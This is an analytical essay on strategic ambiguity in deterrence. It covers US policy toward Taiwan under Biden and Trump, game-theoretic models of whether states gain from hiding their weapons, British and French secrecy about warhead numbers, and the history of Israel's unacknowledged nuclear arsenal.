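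Johnston and colleagues point out that without records of how leaders in Beijing and Taipei make decisions, it is hard to tell whether ambiguity has deterred either of them. Chinese public statements do not help much, because China gains by sounding undeterred whatever its leaders believe. In 2021, for example, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the American policy accurately in a commentary entitled *China's power will crush all US' Taiwan calculation*, but it could have printed that headline whether Xi Jinping put the chance of American intervention at 10% or at 90%.

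China's military preparations are better evidence. The Pentagon has reported for years that China is building forces to keep outside powers away from a war over Taiwan, which would make little sense if Chinese planners expected the United States to stay out. But armed forces also prepare for dangers they consider unlikely. The preparations show that Chinese planners take intervention seriously, but not how likely it seems to the leaders who would order an attack.

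China has not invaded Taiwan under strategic ambiguity, but this is weaker evidence for the policy than it looks. Defenders of ambiguity often cite it, and McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, counts ambiguity among the "policies that have proven effective". China did not invade during the twenty-five years of the treaty either. Suppose ambiguity halves the yearly risk of war from 2% to 1%. The chance of 45 years without war is then about 64% with the policy and 40% without it. Someone who began with even odds on whether the policy works should be only about 61% confident that it does after 45 years of peace.

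Even this is too generous, because for much of that time China could not have taken the island. Turpin, who argues for clarity in a March 2026 Brookings policy brief, writes that in 1982 the strait was for practical purposes an insurmountable moat. Suppose Beijing values a successful invasion at 10 and a failed one at −40. If China has a 10% chance of defeating Taiwan alone, the expected value of invading is −35 even if the United States is certain to stay out, so American policy has nothing to deter. If China's chance rises to 90%, the expected value without intervention is 5. If intervention would make the invasion fail, China now holds back only if it puts the chance of intervention above 5/45, or about 11%. On this reasoning, only the years since China became strong enough to win count as a test of ambiguity, and there have been few of them.

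### The argument over clarity

Turpin argues mainly that ambiguity belonged to a bargain that no longer exists. In 1982 China was weak and shared an enemy with the United States. China now has the world's largest navy and a "no limits" partnership with Moscow, and its forces regularly rehearse attacking or isolating Taiwan. Turpin adds that authoritarian governments often persuade themselves that democracies will not fight, and that vagueness encourages this belief. Turpin concludes that the United States should declare that it is willing to defend Taiwan against aggression, while keeping its One China policy, under which it acknowledges Beijing's claim to the island without endorsing it.

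Turpin says that deterrence succeeds only if Chinese leaders are confident of American will, but under the formula, it can succeed without that confidence. The argument is stronger as a claim that the threshold for deterrence rises as China's forces improve. Turpin gives no evidence of what Beijing now expects, however, so it remains unclear whether ambiguity is already too weak to deter Beijing.

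A declaration would also have practical benefits, whatever Xi thinks. It would let a president prepare the American public for what defending Taiwan would require, and it would make it easier for American and Taiwanese forces to plan in detail how they would fight together, as Turpin wants. They can do some of this planning under ambiguity, but it is hard to agree on wartime tasks when one government will not say whether it would take part.

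Kavanagh challenges Turpin most directly, though both start from the same change in the balance of power. In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, Kavanagh points out that in 1979 the United States could leave open the possibility of defending Taiwan at little risk because it dominated the strait. China's military build-up has since greatly increased the likely losses and risks of intervening. If these give Washington good reason to stay out, Chinese leaders can see that too, and they may not believe a promise to fight. Turpin would answer that the United States has a great deal at stake, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry and its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. Their underlying disagreement is about whether the United States should fight, which a more precise statement can't settle.

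McFaul wants to keep ambiguity because he sees little to gain from abandoning it and fears that a change could give Xi an excuse to escalate. Turpin thinks China has already dropped the restraints of the old bargain, since it uses military threats and economic pressure against Taiwan almost daily. An American guarantee could also make waiting look worse to Beijing, if Beijing read it as making Taiwan's separation permanent. The guarantee would then raise both the chance of intervention that Beijing expects and the chance needed to deter it, so deterrence could become stronger or weaker.

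China Research Center's *Taiwan, Strategic Ambiguity and U.S.-China Engagement* makes a similar case for ambiguity, arguing that Taiwan policy has to fit into the broader U.S. relationship with China. It concedes that a stronger China might see ambiguity as weakness and attack.

McFaul also proposes persuading allies, especially Japan, to be ambiguous about whether they would intervene. If China thought the United States and Japan each had a 30% chance of intervening, independently of each other, it would put the chance that at least one would fight at 51%. The real gain would be smaller, because Japan would be unlikely to fight without the United States. Japan moved the other way in November 2025, when it made a more explicit statement about Taiwan.

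McFaul's other proposals matter as much as the wording of the promise. He argues that the West should have armed Ukraine years before Russia's full-scale invasion, and that weapons should reach Taiwan before a war because shipping them during one would be much harder. The invasion of Ukraine offers little evidence about ambiguity, because Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops in December 2021 and Russia knew the United States would not fight.

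As a compromise, Johnston and colleagues suggest that the United States credibly commit itself both to defending Taiwan and to preventing its formal independence, which they argue would make deterrence strongest. They assume that China mainly wants to stop independence. If China is determined to force unification, a commitment to prevent independence will not satisfy it.

Such a promise also requires the parties to agree on what would break it. In May 2026 Taiwan's presidential office called the Republic of China "a sovereign, independent, democratic country". Taipei considers that a description of the status quo, while Beijing considers it separatist. Around Quemoy it was hard to find out who had fired first. Here the parties know what has happened but disagree about what it means, so a conditional American promise could still leave both sides uncertain.

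Other contributors to the Brookings series looked for ways to influence China short of a full guarantee. According to the overview from Brookings (2026), four of the five authors thought Beijing's calculations could be influenced, and all four saw a need to make Chinese leaders doubt that an attack would be feasible or wise. A government can create this doubt about an attack's success by arming Taiwan and dispersing its own forces, without raising doubt about whether it means what it says.

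### Biden's pledges

Between August 2021 and September 2022, Biden said or implied four times that the United States would defend Taiwan. In the last instance, a CBS interview, he said American forces would do so if there were "an unprecedented attack". Each time, officials said afterwards that policy had not changed. Many commentators thought Biden was speaking out of turn. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2022) argued that his statements and the officials' were consistent with each other because, under the One China policy itself, the United States opposes settling the issue by force.

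Chinese leaders had to decide whether to believe the president, who would give the order, or the officials. Either way, Biden's remarks probably raised their estimate of the likelihood of American intervention, and certainly gave Taipei more reason for confidence. Contrary to what the moral-hazard argument predicts, Taiwan did not declare independence. McFaul notes that its defence budget rose by nearly 14%, to $19 billion, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in December 2022 the government announced that it would extend conscription from four months to a year. These years show that a firmer promise need not make a protégé complacent, but not that it leads one to arm, since the invasion of Ukraine probably did more than Biden's remarks to bring about these measures.

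### Trump and the arms package

In December 2025 Trump approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, and China responded with live-fire drills around the island. Congress approved another package, worth $14 billion, in January 2026, but Trump held it back. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, he told Fox News that the decision "depends on China" and called the package "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). He did not say what he wanted in return, though he had been pushing Beijing to buy more American goods and put pressure on Iran.

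Trump also said he had discussed the sale with Xi "in great detail", according to Arab News' *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (2026). This may conflict with Reagan's 1982 assurance that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* notes that Trump dismissed it as "a long way" in the past. In June Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, gave no date for the sale but said that Trump did support the Six Assurances, Sim reports in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026).

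Trump said that when Xi asked whether he would defend Taiwan, he replied, "I don't talk about that." On its own, this is traditional strategic ambiguity, nearly the same as what Nye told Chinese officials in 1995. But Trump also said that Taiwan was "going independent" because it thought it had the United States behind it. This is the moral-hazard argument, and it suggests that he might blame Taipei for a crisis. He also said he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", which suggests that he is reluctant to fight at all.

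The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the result "unstrategic ambiguity". The phrase is apt, because earlier presidents hid whether they would defend Taiwan while insisting that its fate mattered greatly to the United States. A president who offers to bargain over Taiwan's weapons gives Beijing reason to think Taiwan matters less. If Chinese leaders conclude this, they will think American intervention less likely, even if Trump says nothing more about whether he would fight.

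There are reasons not to read too much into his remarks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that forcing unification would be a "terrible mistake", and Trump insisted that nothing had changed. The institute adds that what Trump says often does not become policy and that support for Taiwan remains strong in Congress. Unpredictability might even deter Xi, if he tends to plan for the worst.

Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, thinks treating security commitments as bargains can help Taiwan defend itself in the near term by speeding up arms transfers, but makes the threat of American punishment less reliable, and expects Beijing to probe with pressure short of war. The frozen arms package has since weakened the claim about faster transfers, at least for now. CNAS's *Beijing Sees One Theater. Washington Should, Too* (2026) argues that mixed signals have already weakened deterrence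 in the Pacific, and that the war with Iran has used up munitions the United States would need there. The munitions shortage is a separate problem from Trump's ambiguity, because it reduces the losses China could expect even if the United States did fight.

Wu found that the share of Taiwanese who believed the United States would defend Taiwan fell by about ten percentage points after Trump's election. Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026) reports that fewer people than before regarded the United States as credible in an Academia Sinica survey in January 2026. However, 58.7% said they would resist an invasion even without American military support.

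Some politicians have drawn a different conclusion. Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the opposition Kuomintang, met Xi in April, and during a visit to the United States in June she seemed to favour keeping Taiwan equally distant from both powers. Taiwan has no other protector, but a state that doubts its protector can also try to come to terms with its adversary. Cheng is far from certain to be her party's candidate in 2028, and other leading Kuomintang figures still want American arms. One of them, the parliamentary speaker Han Kuo-yu, brokered the budget for the weapons that Trump then put on hold.

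In late September the package was still frozen, though Taiwan's defence minister said Washington had assured him its policy was unchanged (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again at the White House that month but did not discuss Taiwan in detail, according to Chew (*Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in relations. The package was still awaiting Trump's approval (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026).

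China's state news agency also reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). "Does not support" is the established American wording, but Xi had apparently hoped that Trump would say "oppose". That would have made Washington's warning to Taipei firmer without making its warning to Beijing clearer.

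## Doubt about hidden weapons as a substitute for arming

Some governments hope that rivals will not attack them if those rivals cannot rule out that they are armed. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt" when describing Saddam Hussein's policy, which did not save Saddam. For it to work, rivals must stay uncertain about something the government could settle whenever it liked, by showing its weapons or, if it has none, by letting inspectors look. By contrast, nobody can prove today what an American president would do in a future crisis over Taiwan.

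### The argument that silence gives the weak away

Suppose ten states have armies of strength 1 to 10, and each can prove its strength without spending or risking anything. If they all stay silent, a rival can only assume the average, 5.5. The states with strengths of 6 to 10 then gain by proving their strength, because the rival is underestimating them. After they do, the rival knows that any silent state has a strength of 5 or less, and assumes the new average, 3. The states with strengths of 4 and 5 now gain by proving their strength, followed by the state with 3 and then the state with 2. Only the weakest state stays silent, and the rival can infer that its strength is 1.

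Economists call this unravelling, and a standard source is a 1981 paper by Sanford Grossman. It applies to facts that inspectors can verify, but not to threats and promises, which anyone can make. If it always held, refusing to admit inspectors would amount to confessing weakness.

In a 1992 model by the economist Joel Sobel, countries have fixed military strengths, and uncertainty about those strengths can deter attacks. This ambiguity protects weak countries, and strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. But the weak cannot keep it if proof of strength always makes an attack less likely. The strong will then provide the proof, and *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) notes that full disclosure is the only equilibrium in that case.

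Their model differs from Sobel's in two ways. The weak country can choose to arm, so its strength is no longer fixed. It can also hide what it would do with the weapons, because no inspector can check its intentions.

### Why an armed state might refuse inspectors

The model has a big power, A, and a small power, B, which starts without advanced weapons. B may be "normal" or "crazy". A crazy B is still rational, but it has different aims and might share its weapons with terrorists. A does not know which type B is, and B does not know how much A would gain from attacking it.

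A first sends B a non-binding message that costs nothing. B then decides whether to invest in weapons and, if it does, learns privately whether the programme has succeeded. Next, B admits or refuses inspectors, and A decides whether to attack. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so B's only reason to refuse them is to keep A guessing.

If A attacks an unarmed B, A gains an amount *a*, which may be negative, and B suffers a loss. If B is armed, A's payoff from attacking falls by *c*, and B recovers part of its loss by using the weapons. If A leaves an armed B alone, A suffers a loss that is larger when B is crazy. If B is normal, it gains nothing from its weapons in peacetime and wants them only for defence.

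A can be one of three types, depending on *a*. A dove would not attack even an unarmed B. A hawk would attack even if it knew that B was armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed B but not an armed one, as long as it had no special reason to think B was crazy. Only the opportunist has any use for inspectors, because only its decision depends on whether B is armed.

Suppose that *a* is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.5, that B has a 10% chance of being crazy, and that *c* is 2. Leaving an armed B alone costs A 2.2 if B is crazy and 0.5 if it is normal. If both kinds of B are equally likely to be armed, the average cost is

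0.1 × 2.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.67

A then attacks an armed B only if *a* is greater than 2 − 0.67, or 1.33. The probability that A is a dove is therefore 40%, an opportunist about 53%, and a hawk about 7%.

Suppose everyone expects B to refuse inspectors, and B surprises A by showing that it has weapons. A may conclude that B is crazy. Attacking is then worth *a* − 2 to A and leaving B alone is worth −2.2, so A attacks whenever *a* is greater than −0.2, which has a probability of 68%. If B shows instead that it has no weapons, A attacks whenever *a* is above zero, which has a probability of 60%. So if A would attack a silent B less than 60% of the time, B does best to stay silent whether or not it is armed, and A can't tell from the silence whether B has weapons.

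This depends on A reading a display of weapons as a sign of craziness, and A has a reason to read it that way. Both kinds of B want to avert an attack, but a crazy B also enjoys having its weapons in peacetime. It therefore gains more from any disclosure that averts an attack, and is more likely to try one. Baliga and Sjöström recount that a North Korean vice foreign minister expressed the same fear about disclosure to visiting American scientists. He said that if they went home and reported that the North already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us".

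A must also fear a crazy B enough to prefer fighting it to leaving it armed. In the example this is true by a small margin, because A loses 2.2 if it leaves a crazy B armed and 2 if it fights. If the first loss fell below 2, proof of weapons would always make A more cautious. An armed B would then want to provide proof, and A could infer from silence that B was unarmed.

### Fewer weapons and more attacks

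The same game has another equilibrium, which Baliga and Sjöström call full disclosure. Here everyone expects an armed B to invite inspectors. Both kinds of B do so, which means that an invitation no longer suggests craziness, and A takes a refusal as proof that B is unarmed. A attacks an armed B about 7% of the time and an unarmed B 60% of the time. With so much to gain from weapons, both kinds of B always invest. If 80% of programmes succeed, B is armed 80% of the time, and the overall chance of an attack is

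0.8 × 6.8% + 0.2 × 60% = 17.4%

In the full-ambiguity equilibrium, B never admits inspectors. Since A cannot see whether B has weapons, building them does not make A less likely to attack, and they help a normal B only if A does attack. A normal B therefore arms only if the chance of an attack exceeds the cost of the programme divided by its expected benefit in a war, a ratio Baliga and Sjöström call the normalised cost. If this ratio is 0.4, B arms only when the chance of an attack is above 40%.

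In this equilibrium, a normal B invests only some of the time. If it always invested, A would attack only 17% of the time and the weapons would not be worth their cost. If it never invested, A would attack about 61% of the time and the weapons would be well worth their cost. In equilibrium, A attacks exactly 40% of the time, which happens when it attacks only if *a* is above 0.5.

An A with *a* equal to 0.5 must then be indifferent between attacking and holding back. This requires B to be armed 42.4% of the time, which means that a normal B invests about 48% of the time. Attacking is then worth 0.5 − 0.424 × 2, or −0.348, and holding back is worth −0.8 × (0.1 × 2.2 + 0.9 × 0.478 × 0.5), which is also −0.348.

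Critics of models in which B arms at random often point out that governments don't decide on weapons programmes that way. Baliga and Sjöström reply that B's choice may only look random to A, because B knows its own costs better than A does. B arms if its programme is cheap enough, and A can't tell whether it is.

The last row of this table assumes that a normal B loses 2 if A attacks and recovers 1 by using its weapons. It leaves out the small cost of inspections.

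| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is armed | 80% | 42% |
| Chance that A attacks | 17% | 40% |
| Average result for a normal B | −0.61 | −0.80 |

Every type of A prefers ambiguity here. Hawks fight in either case and prefer to face fewer weapons. Doves also prefer the other side to have fewer weapons, even though they don't plan to fight. Opportunists lose the information that disclosure would give them, but they gain more from the reduction in arming. Even the opportunist with the least to gain, whose *a* is 0.5, gets −0.348 under ambiguity, compared with −0.436 under disclosure.

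A normal B does worse, which is the opposite of Sobel's result that the weak like ambiguity and the strong do not. Doubt protects an unarmed B from opportunists with little to gain, whose *a* is between 0 and 0.5. But it also leads opportunists with more to gain, between 0.5 and 1.33, to attack a B that turns out to be armed, which they would not have done if they had seen the weapons. In this example, the mistaken attacks harm B more than the protection helps it.

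Ambiguity can nearly halve the chance that a state is armed and still more than double the chance of war. The policy would therefore look like a success if it were judged only by its effect on proliferation.

The result for attacks depends on how A's types are distributed. When *a* is spread evenly, as it is here, ambiguity never produces fewer attacks than disclosure, at any cost low enough for B to arm under disclosure. It can produce fewer when most opportunists have little to gain. Suppose A is still a dove 40% of the time, but *a* is between 0 and 0.5 with probability 50%, between 0.5 and 1.33 with probability 5%, and above 1.33 with probability 5%. Suppose too that weapons are cheaper, with a normalised cost of 0.1. Ambiguity again leaves B armed 42% of the time, but A now attacks only 10% of the time, compared with 16% under disclosure. A normal B gets −0.20 instead of −0.36, and every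 type of A still gains. A government considering deterrence by doubt therefore needs to know whether its rivals are mildly or strongly tempted to attack, which is hard to find out.

The value of ambiguity also depends on the cost of weapons. In the original example, if the normalised cost is above 0.52, a normal B will not arm even when it can hide nothing. Inspections then do no harm, and the usual view that openness is safer is right. Between about 0.33 and 0.52, every type of A prefers ambiguity. Below 0.33, B arms so readily that some opportunists would rather have the information, and below about 0.17 it always arms, with or without inspections. Ambiguity is therefore most useful when weapons are expensive enough that B would rather not buy them, but not so expensive that it would go without them anyway.

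### Asking for inspections

When weapons are fairly cheap, A's types disagree about inspections, and A's opening message affects what B does. In the mixed-inspections equilibrium, opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message, which is in effect a demand for inspections. B then invests in weapons and admits the inspectors if the programme succeeds. Doves, hawks and the remaining opportunists send a conciliatory message, after which a normal B invests less often and never reveals what it has.

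With a normalised cost of 0.25 and the other numbers unchanged from the original example, A sends the tough message if *a* is between about 0.25 and 1.09, roughly a third of the time. B ends up armed 73% of the time and A attacks 23% of the time. Both figures fall between those for full disclosure (80% and 17%) and full ambiguity (67% and 25%). Every type of A likes this mixture at least as much as full disclosure, since any type could get the disclosure result by sending the tough message.

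A hawk intends to attack whatever B does, so it wants B unarmed and sends the same conciliatory message as a dove. B can believe that message only if hawks are rare enough relative to doves. In the example, hawks make up 14.5% of hawks and doves combined, and this share has to be below the normalised cost. If the share were above that cost, B would arm whatever A said, and the mixed equilibrium would no longer exist. Baliga and Sjöström think hawks are probably scarce when the weapons are nuclear, because few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to pass its weapons to terrorists.

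The underlying problem is commitment, one of Fearon's two main explanations for war. B would stay unarmed if A could credibly promise not to take advantage of it, but an opportunist can't do that. By not insisting on inspections, A gives up the knowledge it would need to break the promise. A may still attack by mistake, but it can't pick out an unarmed B as an easy target.

The model treats arming as a single step, but real weapons programmes take several. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a state halfway to a weapon may be especially vulnerable, because a rival has a reason to strike and a chance to do it before the weapon is ready. They left that problem for later work. They also leave out prestige, which a government can gain only from weapons that others know about. If governments care enough about prestige, those with weapons will reveal them, and nobody will believe that a government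 that stays silent is armed.

### When proof of innocence protects

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, judge doubt much less favourably. Their model also has a big power facing a small one whose motives it does not know. A "motivated" government wants nuclear weapons for their own sake, while a normal one has a use for them only in a war. The big power can attack, do nothing, or offer payment for verified disarmament. They solve the game twice, once where the big power cannot see whether the small one has armed and once where inspectors can tell it.

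They do find a case in which doubt helps. Suppose the big power loses 8 by attacking the small one if it is armed and 2 if it is not, and there is a 25% chance that the small power is motivated. If only motivated governments arm, attacking without knowing whether the small power is armed loses the big power 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2, or 3.5, on average. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a motivated government with nuclear weapons is more than 3.5/0.25, or 14. With inspections, the big power can see which governments have armed and knows they are motivated, so it is willing to attack if the harm is more than 8. If the harm is between 8 and 14, and buying the small power off would be worse for the big power than attacking it, ambiguity prevents an attack that inspections might bring on.

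Other conditions must also hold. The small power must expect to come out ahead if it arms and the big power then attacks, even after paying for the weapons and the fighting. Otherwise, under inspections, the big power's threat to attack any government caught arming is enough to keep both normal and motivated governments unarmed, and it never has to attack. A motivated government must also value keeping its weapons more than using them in a war. Even then, the big power and the normal government do equally well with or without inspections. Only the motivated government, the one the big power is worried about, gains from the doubt.

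Benson and Wen conclude that deterrence by doubt is rare. They divide the possible situations into six regions, and ambiguity makes war less likely in only one of them. In the others, inspections lead to less conflict or make no difference. This count gives their conclusion some support, but many real governments could fall into one region, even a small one.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what the big power wants. In Benson and Wen's model, the big power wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would only lose by attacking an unarmed state, so a small power that proves it is unarmed is safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power may want something else, such as the small power's territory or a change of government, and proof that the small power is unarmed removes the deterrent to attacking it. Both kinds of big power exist, and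 a small power may face one of each. It might then want to reassure a distant power that it has no weapons while leaving a hostile neighbour unsure, which is hard to do when inspectors publish their findings.

Benson and Wen also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. They counted 190 members, with only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea outside. They ask why nearly every country would give up doubt about its weapons if that doubt were so useful. Part of the answer must be that most countries never seriously wanted nuclear weapons and had no attacker to deter, so they gave up very little by accepting inspections.

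Their best candidate for successful deterrence by doubt is India before its nuclear tests of 1998. India had two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and enough fissile material to build weapons quickly. The United States worried less about an Indian bomb than a North Korean one, and generally preferred India to leave the details of its programme vague. But India also wanted the status of a nuclear power, which it could not get from weapons it did not acknowledge. It gave up the ambiguity by testing, much as Baliga and Sjöström's remark about prestige would suggest.

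### Using doubt to win concessions

A government may also want to leave others unsure whether it is armed so that it can bargain. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) argue that an ambiguous weapons programme can win concessions that an obvious one cannot. In their model, a big power pays a small one to disarm only when it is unsure whether the small one has armed. If payment were certain, the small power could save the expense of arming and collect the money anyway, but the big power would anticipate this and would not pay a government it knew to be unarmed.

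North Korea, for example, froze its nuclear programme under the 1994 Agreed Framework in exchange for two nuclear power reactors, fuel oil and security guarantees. At the time, outsiders knew little about how far the programme had got. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

When the same scholars added inspections to the model two years later, the advantage of ambiguity disappeared. Wherever ambiguity sometimes produced a payment, inspections always did, because the big power no longer risked paying a government with nothing to give up. This only partly helps non-proliferation, since even a normal government then builds weapons in order to be paid to give them up. Benson and Wen see a milder version of the bargain in the civilian nuclear help that treaty members receive, which came to $114 million for 890 projects in 2010. That is about $128,000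 a project, which would hardly persuade a government determined to have nuclear weapons to give them up.

### Why armed states hide their numbers

Nobody doubts that Britain and France have nuclear weapons, so neither can rely on deterrence by doubt in the sense used so far. But both have recently become more secretive about how many they have.

In 2010 Britain announced that its stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, with up to 160 operationally available, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile* (2010). The government then planned to cut the ceiling to 180 by the mid-2020s, but in March 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and its deployed warheads and missiles. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* justifies this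 ambiguity on the grounds that it "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a deliberate first strike less likely.

The policy has continued after a change of government. In August 2026 the UK government's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent*, a guide written mainly for members of parliament, said Russia had over 4,000 available warheads and China around 600. It gave no figure for Britain, but said Britain had the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

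France followed in March 2026, when President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and said that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal. The French Ministry of Defence's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* confirms the decision. It says that France cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads in 2008, and promises "adequate transparency" about doctrine, organisation and modernisation. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the arsenal at around 290 warheads before the increase, and notes that France had emphasised openness about its size for decades. Macron said in his *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026) that he wanted to cut short any speculation, though withholding the number seems unlikely to do that.

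The British argument makes sense if an attacker might think it could survive retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's defences could stop 40 warheads, and that the submarine Britain always keeps at sea carried exactly 40. A rival that knew both numbers might be tempted to destroy the other submarines in port and rely on its defences to stop the retaliation. If the rival knew only that the submarine might carry 30 warheads or 60, it couldn't count on stopping them all. But hiding the number helps only when the true figure is close to the number the rival could stop. If Britain clearly had more than enough warheads to overwhelm those defences, publishing the figure would deter just as well.

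Britain's silence about its warhead numbers is weaker evidence of a small arsenal than the unravelling argument implies, because a large arsenal is also awkward to publish. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, silence is hard to interpret when the strong also have a reason for it. When Britain announced the higher warhead ceiling and the new secrecy, Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, called the secrecy "a blow to nuclear transparency" in a statement reproduced by Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

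Britain has also kept the ceiling on its nuclear arsenal public. The ceiling does little for deterrence because it sets no minimum, but it limits the size of the arsenal that rivals must plan for. France now publishes neither a ceiling nor a count. The French ministry says that France rejects parity with other nuclear powers and will not join an arms race, but rivals who don't know how far France will expand its arsenal may still plan for a larger increase than it intends.

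Secrecy has not replaced arming in Britain or France. Each country stopped publishing figures in the same announcement that allowed for more warheads, and Britain was the first Western nuclear power to enlarge its stockpile since the Cold War, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021). The secrecy may also hide little. Before the 2010 announcement, two independent analysts had estimated the British stockpile at 200 warheads, 25 below the ceiling the government then disclosed.

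## Israel's unacknowledged arsenal

Outsiders have a fairly good idea of Israel's arsenal too. In November 2026 two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated it at 90 nuclear warheads, the same as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile, *Israel*, gives the same number but says Israel may have enough plutonium for 187 to 277 weapons. Hardly anyone doubts that the arsenal exists, though there is some doubt about how large it is and when Israel would use it.

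The Israeli government says only that Israel will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Israel's rivals are so sure the weapons exist that this statement can't deter them by creating doubt. *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity, Arms Control Policy, and Iran*, a 2013 paper by three analysts at the Israeli security institute INSS, denies that the secrecy is meant to fool anyone and argues that it is valuable because it lets Israel keep a low profile.

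### What an announcement would change

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Israel's nuclear arsenal is nearly common knowledge, because governments know what other governments believe about it. But Israel has never officially confirmed it, so a government that would rather not respond can still treat the question as open.

Suppose the ruler of a neighbouring country puts the burden of a nuclear programme at 50 and its security benefit at 35, so the programme isn't worth having for security alone. But a ruler who does nothing about an enemy's bomb may look weak to the army, the public and other governments. Suppose the harm to the ruler from looking weak is 5 while the bomb has only been reported in the foreign press, and 30 once the enemy has announced it. Arming avoids that harm, so an announcement raises the total benefit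 of arming from 40 to 65. The ruler then arms, even though the ruler's estimate of the enemy's weapons hasn't changed.

The announcement would add very little to deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 by conquering Israel and lose 900 if Israel retaliated with nuclear weapons. By the earlier formula, the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is above 10%. If it is 98% sure that Israel has the weapons and thinks there is an even chance Israel would use them to avoid conquest, it puts the chance of retaliation at 49%. Official confirmation would raise that to 50%.

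In this example, silence prevents a rival from arming while barely weakening deterrence. It works only on rulers who would prefer not to respond. A ruler who wants nuclear weapons anyway might welcome an Israeli announcement as an excuse, but doesn't need it.

### From a hidden reactor to an unwritten bargain

CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026) recounts that in early 1960, American diplomats were flying over the Negev desert in an Israeli helicopter when one asked about a large construction site. Their Israeli escort called it a "textile factory". The site was the Dimona nuclear reactor, which Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion acknowledged that December. Israel still maintained that the reactor's purpose was peaceful.

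At this stage Israel was trying to deceive others, mainly the United States. In July 1963 President Kennedy warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. American scientists inspected the site in 1964 and reported that it could not make weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, they wrongly assumed that Israel had no plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Israel had built one underneath the reactor. CNN cites an Israeli documentary in which a former intelligence chief says officials walled off the lift before inspectors arrived.

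Declassified American records show how Israel went from deceiving Washington to reaching an understanding with it. The historian Avner Cohen used these records in two books, *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), and has helped the National Security Archive obtain and publish many more records.

From 1965, Israel repeatedly promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel, tried to find out what Israel meant by the word. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that in his personal view a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing them or publicly acknowledging them. Warnke thought that having all the physical parts of a weapon was enough. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), President Johnson had told Warnke not to press the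 point, and the letters that completed the sale let each government keep its own interpretation.

Israel's pledge sounded like a promise not to build nuclear weapons. As Rabin interpreted it, however, Israel could build as many as it liked without breaking the pledge, but announcing them would break it.

After Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his advisers spent months debating whether to make Israel stop its nuclear programme. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in July that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Nixon would not use the jets as leverage. *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969) probably helps to explain why. Kissinger, the national security adviser, preferred that Israel not have nuclear weapons, but doubted that the United States could control the programme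 or should try. He thought Washington might at least persuade Israel to keep the weapons secret, and that this would be enough because the international implications "are not triggered until it becomes public knowledge".

Kissinger worried most about the Soviet response. Publicity about the weapons, he wrote in a passage quoted by Ynetnews, might "spark a Soviet nuclear guarantee for the Arabs" and make the United States more likely to be drawn in. Pressure on Israel could also produce the publicity it was meant to avoid. Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969* reports that if Washington held back the jets and Israel complained in public, the administration would have to explain its decision and would thereby reveal the weapons.

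Kissinger's memorandum also gives two arguments against telling Israel that Washington wanted only secrecy, and both have held up well. Doing so would make the United States complicit and leave it with a record it could not defend, given its stated wish to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It would also let Israel show the world "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any promise.

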